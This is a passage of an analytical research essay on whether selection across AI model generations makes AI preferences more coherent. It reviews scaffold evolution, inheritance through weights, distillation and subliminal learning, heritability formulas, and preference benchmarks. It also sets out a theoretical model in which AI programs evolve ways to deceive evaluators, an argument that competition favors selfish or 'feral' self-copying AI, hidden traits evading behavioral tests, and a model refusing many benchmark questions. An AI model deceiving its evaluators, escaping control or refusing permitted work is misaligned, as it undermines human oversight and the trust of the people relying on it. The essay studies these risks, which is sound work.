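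Some inherited parts had no apparent effect. The final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution with a lucky high score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. A consistency check could spread through a lineage the same way, by arriving in the same rewrite as a useful change.

#### Coherence in the scaffold and in the weights

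All the agents that compete in one of these scaffold loops run on the same weights, so for preferences stored in the weights, the spread σ_Y among candidates is zero. The correlated response is therefore also zero, and these preferences stay the same even after a thousand generations a year. A scaffold can still change which of them the agent acts on.

Researchers could separate coherence added by a scaffold from coherence in the model's weights by combining each of two scaffolds with each of two models and asking all four agents the same preference questions. The answers would show how much coherence varies with the scaffold and how much with the model. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of coding ability. On SWE-bench, their evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini's from 23 to 33 percent, although it had evolved with neither model.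 On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one point each.

The weaker result deserves as much attention as the stronger one because, as Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, researchers who evolve the text around a frozen model typically report only the benchmark on which it helps. If a scaffold's effect on coding depends this much on the model and the task, its effect on coherence may too. A developer who discards the scaffold when a better model arrives also loses any coherence the scaffold added.

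### What could enter the next model's training

A developer could try the products of ASI-Evolve directly in its next training run. Xu and colleagues used its cleaning methods to reduce 672 billion tokens of academic text to 504 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for a model trained on the original text. A separate search of 300 rounds found ten reinforcement learning algorithms that beat GRPO, a widely used method, on a 4-billion-parameter model. Three of them gave clear improvements on a 14-billion-parameter model. Frontier models are far larger, so the gains may not carry over.

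Of the three, a new reinforcement learning algorithm seems the most likely to affect coherence, because this stage of training shapes what a model chooses to do. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One evolved algorithm instead compares each reward with every other reward in the group, limits the influence of large differences, and averages the results. This changes how strongly training favors each answer but not their order, so the model would still learn from a complete ranking. Xu and colleagues tested the algorithms on subjects such as mathematics, coding and finance, so the effect on preferences is unknown.

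Evolved scaffolds can affect a model's weights less directly. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a method that starts with several related scaffolds. When the basic agent fails at a task, another scaffold may succeed, and training then transfers the successful behavior into a single model. A habit of checking new choices against old ones could move from a scaffold's code into the weights this way, if it helped on the training tasks. The model would then keep the habit without the scaffold, and later models trained from those weights would start with it.

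Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents like theirs could eventually rewrite their own training scripts, which would expose the weights to selection as well. They did not try this because training a model takes so much computation. ASI-Evolve kept its rounds short by training tiny models. If a loop trained a full-sized model for every candidate, each generation would again take weeks or months. Cursor's five-hour loop avoids that delay only because it adjusts a single model instead of selecting among several.

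## What descendants inherit, and how redesign competes with selection

When a developer keeps the most coherent of several models, the choice has a lasting effect only if the next generation inherits some of that coherence. Cattle inherit traits through DNA, while AI models can inherit them through weights, training text, distillation, code, written rules and graders. These channels differ greatly in how much of a parent model's character they pass on.

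### The channels

Descendants inherit preferences most faithfully through copied weights, because a descendant that starts from its parent's weights starts with all of its parent's preferences. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that exact copies alone would leave no differences for selection to act on. But developers usually train the copied weights further, which makes them differ.

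Text written by earlier models passes on their traits less exactly, but developers train on a great deal of it. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, by the biologist Giorgio Gilestro, models wrote over 98 percent of the data in the documented cases of alignment training at frontier laboratories. Distillation deliberately uses such text to train a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers. When Hintze trained a child model on samples from a small language model, the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

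Developers carry over code and training recipes even when they train a model from scratch. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts this as inheritance too, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Composer 2.5, for example, reused its predecessor's recipe but not its weights.

Developers can also write a specification of how their models should behave and train every new model to follow it. This makes successive generations resemble each other, but it does not make coherence more heritable. Heritability is the share of a difference between parents that reappears between their descendants, and a fixed specification gives every descendant the same target, whichever model it came from. The specification would pass on differences between parents only if each model revised it for its own successors.

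A model that grades a new model's answers during training also passes on its own preferences, including any inconsistency in them. If one grader scores all the candidates, they all move toward the same preferences, but differences between lineages can persist if each lineage grades its own descendants.

A model trained on the answers of several coherent parents can still be incoherent. Suppose one parent ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Each parent's preferences are transitive, but a developer who trains a new model on their majority answers teaches it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

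### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the copy about its favorite animal. With the model's default system prompt, a short text that precedes every conversation, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 9 percent before training to as much as 50 percent. It reached 98 percent when both training and testing used a different system prompt.

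The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. With the default instructions, the wolf almost disappeared from the answers when the add-on was very small, peaked at a medium size and fell back to about 10 percent when the add-on was very large. Training all the weights removed the effect. The effect also weakened when the context changed. At the add-on size that had produced the 50 percent, deleting the default instructions after training cut the rate to 13 percent.

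Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must be related. Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights, which cause training on the teacher's output to move the student toward the teacher. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer requires neither LoRA nor a teacher and student with the same starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Its experiments used models without any chat training, which may explain some of the difference. The strength of this channel in commercial training is unknown.

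A model can also pass on related traits together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how data from a teacher with one preference changed a student's other preferences, and found clusters of related traits. Some students developed a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical to it. A developer that selected one trait could therefore also change related traits in the next generation. Nobody has tested whether coherence belongs to such a cluster.

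#### One trait over ten generations

These experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten steps in a row in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. Each student then wrote the lists used to train the next. No weights passed from one generation to the next, and only the first model saw the word "owl".

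The original model never mentioned owls in its answers about animals. The first model mentioned them in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. The trait lost almost half its strength in the first step, then an average of about a tenth of what remained in each later step.

Three separate lineages kept the preference to the end, but Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the numbers-only filter. Two of eight starting models wrote so much ordinary text that the filter removed about 98 percent of their output, which left their descendants little to learn from. All the training used LoRA, so the result does not answer Nief and colleagues' objection.

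A model could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving models. Pushing the original model's activity in the direction that a tenth-generation model's had shifted made the original mention owls. A lineage could likewise carry preferences that a behavioral test of coherence misses.

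### How much retention matters

Losing even a tenth of a trait per generation limits how far selection can raise it over many generations. In the earlier example, coherence rose by 0.06 standard deviations per generation as a by-product of selection for coding, on the assumption that descendants keep every earlier gain. If each generation instead keeps only a fraction b of the accumulated lead and adds 0.06, the lead levels off at 0.06/(1 − b), where each generation loses as much as it gains.

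| Share of the lead kept each generation | Lead after 4 generations | Lead after 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24 | 3.0 | None |
| 99% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 56% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last two rows use the rates from the later and first steps of the owl experiment, though there is no evidence that coherence would pass on at the same rates. After one year, the difference between 99 and 90 percent would hardly show at four generations a year, but at fifty, the lineage at 99 percent would still be becoming more coherent while the one at 90 percent would have stopped. As with the programs in Avida, shorter generations bring a lineage to its limit sooner but don't raise that limit.

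### Several generations of retraining and merging

Gilestro tested how far the mathematics of population genetics applies to lineages of models. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge is a set of items with different frequencies, and each child learns from n samples of its parent's output. Biologists use the same process to describe genetic drift, the random loss of rare variants in a small population. On average, diversity falls to 1 − 1/n of its previous value each generation, and an item that disappears does not come back.

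Real data help maintain diversity across model generations, as immigrants do in a population. If each generation also learns from m real samples, and these are a small minority of its training set, diversity settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 percent, however large the rest of the training set is. Rare items require more real data. Keeping an item that appears once in 10,000 real samples takes about 10,000 real samples per generation.

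In population genetics, the remainder, 1/(2m + 1), also measures how far separate populations drift apart. If this carries over to coherence, the human-written text that developers add to every generation pulls all lineages toward the same source. That would protect them from random decay, but it would also reduce the differences that selection between lineages could act on.

Gilestro then followed three lineages of real language models for six generations. Each child started from its parent's add-on weights and learned one new skill, with 150 examples of older skills to prevent forgetting. In lineages that could refuse to merge, accuracy on the first skill went from 0.85 to 0.88. Retention was much better than in the owl experiment, where every generation restarted from the original model.

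Mandatory merging lowered accuracy. Lineages that had to average their weights with a contemporary in every generation ended at 27 percent accuracy across all six skills, compared with 80 percent for lineages that never merged. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back gave 66 percent. In another test, replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation raised average accuracy sooner but hardly changed the final level, because a single add-on could not hold much more.

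Merges between models failed when the parents had learned to answer the same kind of question in different ways, such as "yes/no" and "1/2". Long separate training on unrelated tasks did not harm the merges. Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance is a convention for answering a class of questions. A stable ranking of outcomes could well be such a convention. If so, two coherent models with the same ranking would pass it on, but two with different rankings might merge badly.

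### Estimating the heritability of coherence

Breeders estimate heritability by plotting offspring against parents and measuring the slope of the best-fitting line. For one-parent lineages the slope is

b = Cov(parent, child) / Var(parent).

Suppose four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test of coherence, and a developer builds several descendants from each by the same method. The descendants' average scores are 71, 73, 79 and 81. The slope of descendants' scores against parents' scores is 0.36, so a 10-point difference between two parents corresponds, on average, to a 3.6-point difference between their descendants. The descendants average 76 overall, one point more than the parents, and that point is part of the transmission term.

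For the test, researchers could ask each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and count how often three choices form a cycle. They would need to repeat the test, because random error in the parents' scores makes the measured slope too shallow. If a fifth of the variance in those scores is noise, a true slope of 0.45 will look like 0.36. They would also need to give all the descendants the same new data, grader and written rules. Otherwise, models from one company could resemble their parents only because the company treats all its models alike.

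Researchers in other fields have measured heritability in simulated populations. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) describes regressions of simulated robots' traits, such as speed and number of limbs, on their parents' average. Heritability depended on how the robots' designs were encoded, with a tree-like code giving higher values for every trait. In *Machine Zygote* (2026), simulated agents each had two parents, and parentage explained part of the variation in five behaviors before the agents had learned anything. Replacing one parent's inherited code shifted those behaviors more than random mutation did, which shows that the inherited code helped cause them.

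Nobody appears to have published such a regression for coherence in language models. The owl experiment comes closest to measuring inheritance over several generations, but it tracked a trait that researchers had installed at full strength. A regression needs ordinary differences between models, which may be passed on more or less faithfully than an installed trait.

### Harris's tree of designs

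Heritability means that descendants resemble their parents at least somewhat. Harris considers AI systems that design their successors, which may hardly resemble them. In his model, every possible program is a point on an infinite tree, and branches lead from each program to those it might design. Unlike DNA mutation, which can reverse itself, this process never returns to an earlier point.

Let y_m(t) be the amount of program m running in generation t. The amount of program n in the next generation is

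y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t).

Q_nm is the probability that program m designs program n. The fitness f_m is the computing power that people give to m's descendants. People therefore control only which of the existing branches grow.

A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation of all its descendants together. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's lineage is ahead by 3 to 2 after one generation but behind by 3 to 1,024 after ten. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, and Harris proves that the lineage with the lower exponent eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

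A trait can spread because the agents that have it design good successors, even if those agents score no better themselves. An agent that follows one research plan consistently might have this advantage. A breeder's equation based on current scores would not account for this advantage.

#### When fitness rises

Nothing in the tree guarantees progress, because every program might design successors worse than itself. Harris first adds the condition that each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself. The population's long-run average growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness that any program can reach, but fitness can still go up and down forever.

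The stronger condition, η-locking, requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. Locked copies therefore preserve any good design that appears, while other descendants continue to vary. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

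The locked copies also eventually take over the population. Selection succeeds in this model because exact copying protects its gains from redesign. A laboratory could create similar conditions by keeping every good model in service, unchanged, alongside its redesigned successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is similar, but it keeps old agents as possible parents and does not let them multiply.

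The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its descendants far outnumber every locked copy, and many of those descendants may be useless. This can happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population can remain unfit even as average fitness rises.

#### Deception, and a possible parallel for coherence

Harris applies the theorem to programs with two parts, one for real capability and one for deceiving evaluators. Both parts add to fitness, and descendants inherit each independently of the other. Under η-locking and limited fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward fooling people.

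The proof would also work with coherence in place of deception. If coherence increased fitness even slightly and was inherited independently of capability, selection would eventually drive it to its maximum. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and with a very small advantage it could take an enormous number of generations. The model also excludes communication between AI systems, merging, and partial reuse of old code. Real developers do all three, so the clean separation between lineages is the model's least realistic feature.

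### When learning outruns selection

Lo and Zhao's comparison of adaptation speeds shows what happens when descendants improve as well as compete. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation, either the first action succeeds for everyone who chooses it, with probability p, or the second does, with probability 1 − p. Individuals who choose the wrong action leave no offspring.

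The fastest-growing lineage chooses the first action with probability p. If p is 0.6, its members choose the less promising action 40 percent of the time. An individual that maximized its own expected offspring would always choose the more promising action, and a lineage of such individuals would die out the first time that action failed. Selection here therefore favors a lineage that mixes its actions over one whose members each appear to maximize consistently.

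The environment then changes, from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6 in their example, and most individuals still have the old behavior. Lo and Zhao measure the population's lost growth and derive the long-run rate at which it shrinks under three mechanisms:

- Darwinian, with selection only: 2Δ, where Δ is the adapted lineage's advantage in average log growth per generation.
- Lamarckian, with learning that descendants inherit: −2 log(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the remaining gap that learning closes each generation.
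- Agent-directed, with learning plus a search among n variants: −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G, where G is the average gain from the best variant.

The agent-directed mechanism is always faster than the Lamarckian one, which is faster than selection only if λ, the share of the gap that learning closes per generation, exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8 percent, and Lo and Zhao assume 10 percent. The rates are then 0.16 for selection, 0.21 for the Lamarckian mechanism and 0.82 for the agent-directed one.

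Learning's long-run rate is thus only 30 percent higher than selection's, although learning cut the recovery time from 145 generations to 22. Most of that saving arises because learners don't have to wait for a rare type to spread. The adapted type starts at one in ten thousand, and by Lo and Zhao's formula it needs roughly log(10,000)/Δ, or 114 generations, to become common. After that, learning has only a modest advantage. Cutting the remaining loss from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes selection 15 more generations and learners 11.

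Slow learning can interfere with selection. If λ were 5 percent, the long-run rate with learning would be 0.10, lower than the 0.16 under selection alone. Selection still operates, but learning keeps improving the poorly adapted lineage, so the two lineages become alike before one replaces the other. The speed of learning then limits how fast the population can finish adapting.

Search speeds up adaptation much more than this kind of learning does. In the example, one variant closes up to half the remaining gap, and a single variant per generation raises the rate from 0.21 to 0.82. An unlimited number of variants would raise it to at most 1.6. Picking the best of several variants is a round of selection, but most of the benefit comes from the redesign, since with a single variant there is nothing to pick from.

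The ranking assumes that learning and search always move toward the right behavior. Lo and Zhao separately examine the case of a wrong target, which matters for the accuracy of evaluation. For coherence, however, developers have no target at all. Automated researchers who improve coding ability might change coherence in either direction, and neither λ nor G gives the size of that change.

### Natural selection or domestication?

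Hendrycks argues that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection and that fast development does not undermine inheritance, since each version still resembles the one before even when many versions appear in a short time. He expects competition to favor selfish agents. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so a company using the first may outcompete one using the second.

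Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are only a minimum. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Typical natural selection has faithful but imperfect copying, small blind changes, and traits that pass only from parents to offspring. AI development is far from this, because developers make large planned changes, borrow ideas, and control reproduction much as breeders do. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, but Boudry and Friederich do not equate domestication with safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI systems for warfare.

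They accept that Hendrycks could be right about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human control and compete for resources. But they do not think AI systems in charge of their own evolution would necessarily return to blind selection, because such systems could plan their successors too. They answer the objection that a selfish AI might pretend to be docile by saying that it assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A Darwinian version of the objection would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

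This answer is weaker for coherence than for selfishness. Developers have reason to watch for selfish behavior, but a slow rise in coherence would probably look like better reliability, and few would want to reverse it. Controlling reproduction does not prevent by-products either. Holstein fertility declined for forty years while dairy breeders controlled their herds' reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich's point about large changes and borrowed traits is stronger. Hendrycks is correct that any influence of one generation on the next is enough for selection to apply, but how much of selection's effect survives each redesign matters more. At 56 percent retention, the lead in the earlier table never exceeds 0.14 standard deviations.

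In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument. He wanted the model to assume that people, at least at first, reproduce the AI systems that please them, and that they can use contracts to align an AI's incentives with their own. Harris's model covers the first assumption, because people allocate the computing power. Its deception result suggests that this assumption is less reassuring than Cowen hoped, since an AI can please people by misleading them. The model has no contracts, so it doesn't test the second assumption.

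### Does automation favor copying or redesign?

Automated research favors copying in scaffolds, because an agent that edits a few lines of a scaffold leaves the rest of the parent's code intact. It can also favor copying in weights if developers keep training the same model over many rounds, as in Gilestro's lineages. As models write and grade more of their successors' training material, new models may resemble their predecessors more closely even when they are trained from scratch.

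From one base model to the next, automation is more likely to favor redesign over selection. If AI researchers find more ideas, they will put more changes into each training run, and any of these changes could alter coherence in every candidate. Selection among the candidates cannot remove a change they all share.

Suppose selection again adds 0.06 standard deviations of coherence per generation, while each redesign randomly shifts all candidates up or down by about 0.5. If descendants keep everything, selection adds 0.24 over four generations, and the random shifts add up to about 1.0 in one direction or the other. Over fifty generations, the figures are 3.0 and 3.5. After about 70 generations, selection has the larger effect, because its gains accumulate in the same direction while the random shifts partly cancel out.

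Selection loses this advantage if redesign is consistently biased against coherence, or if descendants keep only part of their parents' lead. If each round of redesign lowers coherence by 0.1 standard deviations on average, fifty rounds remove 5 standard deviations while selection adds 3. If descendants keep only 90 percent of their parents' lead, the gain from selection levels off at 0.6 standard deviations, while random shifts continue to move the lineage by about 1.1 in either direction, however many generations follow.

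Redesign will probably affect the preferences in the weights of new base models far more than selection will, because these models have few generations, large shared changes and loose inheritance. Automation could make selection for coherence effective in long lines of fine-tuned models or scaffolds, where each version copies nearly all of the last. Even there, selection would raise coherence only if developers tended to keep the more coherent versions.

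## Whether the systems that get chosen are the more coherent ones

The earlier calculations assumed a correlation of 0.1 between coherence and coding ability. That figure was only an illustration, and the true correlation could be larger, zero or negative. To estimate it, one first has to separate three properties that people often merge under the name of consistency. Take an AI agent that buys supplies for a factory:

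- **Reliability on repeated tasks:** given the same order every Monday, the agent fills it correctly every Monday.
- **Consistency of stated preferences:** however someone words the questions, the agent ranks the suppliers the same way, without cycles.
- **Pursuit of one goal across contexts:** whether it is negotiating, scheduling deliveries or answering email, the agent works toward the same end.

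Two of the three properties are forms of coherence, one in a system's answers and the other in its actions, and a system can have either without the other. Reliability is not coherence in the sense used here, since a pocket calculator is reliable but has no preferences.

### Reliability

Leading models answer easy questions correctly almost every time, but they are noticeably less reliable when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent. Part of the drop is arithmetic,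 since a model with 97 percent accuracy gets four independent questions all right only 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built every family from a question that at least one of five test models had missed, so failures in everyday use are probably rarer.

On harder questions, a single score can hide much more inconsistency across wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on several wordings of each question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the median accuracy was 49.3 percent. The median model got 18.5 percent of the questions right under every wording and 76.6 percent right under at least one.

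In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 as agents, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Over the two years accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability, which counts robustness and well-judged confidence as well as consistency, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

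Under this formula, selection for capability can lower consistency. When an agent improves from solving a hard task 10 percent of the time to solving it half the time, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time. Developers who keep the highest scorers should therefore expect consistency to rise on tasks that agents have nearly mastered and fall on tasks that agents are just beginning to solve.

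Choosing by score can also miss differences in robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks with one element disturbed at a time. Models with identical scores on the undisturbed tasks saw their scores fall by very different amounts. The robustness ranking also depended on the benchmark, with Kimi K3 the most robust model on one and average on the other.

### Stated preferences

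The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025. Its researchers took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

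P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If the gap is 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. The better the fitted utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. One weakness of the method is that it averages answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent when it is actually inconsistent.

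Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each outcome from the same list, three worse and three better, to form a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a nature reserve, for example, might run from a neglected reserve to a thriving one. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5, and had 16 model configurations compare every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers the reserve to a new library should prefer a better reserve to the library at least as often.

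The models' preference for the ladder outcome never dropped from one step to the next in an average of 59.5 percent of these comparisons, with a range of 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Ambiguous ladders cannot explain the failures, because the models chose the better step 97 percent of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

The result contradicts *Utility Engineering* less than it appears to, because one reversal anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, a chance of about 8 percent at each of the six transitions would produce the average. The larger disagreement is about scale. The table gives the share of comparisons without a reversal for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

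| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning affected scores more than model size did, and the mid-sized model beat the largest in both columns. But reasoning did not help every family. The score of GLM-4.5, an open model from China, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning.

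The test would also give a high score to a model that always chose the ladder outcome, whichever step it saw, because that model would never show a reversal. Opus 4.6, which had also written the ladders, got the highest score with reasoning on. But its choices changed little from step to step, and a statistical test showed an upward trend in only 58 percent of its comparisons, the lowest share of all. Opus 4.6 may have had strong preferences that a better or worse reserve could not overturn, or it may have paid little attention to the differences.

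### Newer models and gambles

Choices under risk show a clearer change between generations. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens of an invented currency or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure payment. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, below the gamble's expected value of 10, so it gave up expected winnings for safety. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers rose in whole tokens.

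Mikaelson and colleagues then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families in 21 situations, from farming decisions to an AI's own computing power. The setting changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 situations, GPT-4o in 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and DeepSeek V3 in 5. It changed their successors' choices in at most one. Most of the older models could already calculate the expected value and rarely got it wrong, but they more often chose against it because of the setting. In the GPT family, the share of answers that ignored the setting altogether rose from 35 to 93 percent.

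This is evidence of growing uniformity, but coherence requires more than applying one rule uniformly. A cautious agent can also be coherent, because preferring a sure amount to a gamble is rational if each additional unit adds less utility. A model that maximizes whichever quantity a question mentions may have no stable way to trade one quantity against another. All the gambles were hypothetical and had even odds.

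More capable models do not necessarily become more uniform. Claude Opus 5, a recent model, was strongly cautious in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. When it faced the same choice repeatedly, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for three rival models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

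### From preferences to behavior

A stable ranking matters for selection only if it affects what a system does. *Utility Engineering* includes one test of this, using open-ended questions such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but the test covers only what models say they would do.

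Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models in four domains, such as saving animals of different species. The rankings predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high in one version and an outcome it ranked low in the other. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the promised reward. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the comparison with other changes to the prompt, for 28 combinations of model and task.

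| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Wins for the changed prompt | Combinations with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high | Reward it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful consequence of winning | No consequence | 40.5% | – |

The models could clearly write better when the prompt called for it, but offering rewards they preferred made no detectable difference. Consequences did have some effect, since the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

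The finding counts against treating a fitted ranking as a set of goals. It is weaker evidence that the models have no goals, because a model that consistently aims to serve its user would also ignore a bonus for itself. The result also does not cover every kind of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman note that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' preferences reflected in their donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance.

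### Errors on long tasks

If a capable system did pursue one wrong goal, its mistakes should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average is 12, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1, and incoherence is 1/(4 + 1), or 20 percent.

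Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the incoherent share of their errors. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because hard questions take longer.

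Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

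Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model's behavior becomes less erratic. For example, if a larger model cuts squared bias from 4 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 33 to 50 percent. For selection, the total number of failures matters more than this share. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, and nobody has yet shown whether the trend holds for the much longer tasks that agents do now.

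### What developers and users reward

Of the three properties, reliability has the clearest market value. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But the value of reliability depends on whether a person checks the work. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their lapses because a person reviews the code before using it. An agent that issues refunds without supervision has no such check, so 90 percent accuracy, which is good enough for an assistant, may be unacceptable. As more agents work unsupervised, customers should pay more for reliability.

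Developers still seem to train for some aspects of coherence more than others. Rabanser and colleagues found clear progress in safety and in how well agents' stated confidence matches their results, but little in consistency between runs. They inferred that developers deliberately optimize the first two.

Very few customers choose a model because its stated preferences are consistent. Someone who buys a coding agent never learns whether it ranks things like parrots and property rights consistently. Ajayi and colleagues argue that coherent values make a system easier to trust, and they suggest using their ladders as a training reward. If developers did that, coherence could rise quickly, but mostly through training rather than selection among finished models.

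Pursuing one goal is useful within a task but often harmful beyond it. A user wants an agent to work on one problem for six hours, then drop it completely when told to. An agent that carried one job's aims into the next would lose customers. A good assistant could be described as having the single goal of giving each user what they want, and its choices might then fit a utility function very well. But it would still score as inconsistent on a test of fixed preferences, because it would choose differently for different people.

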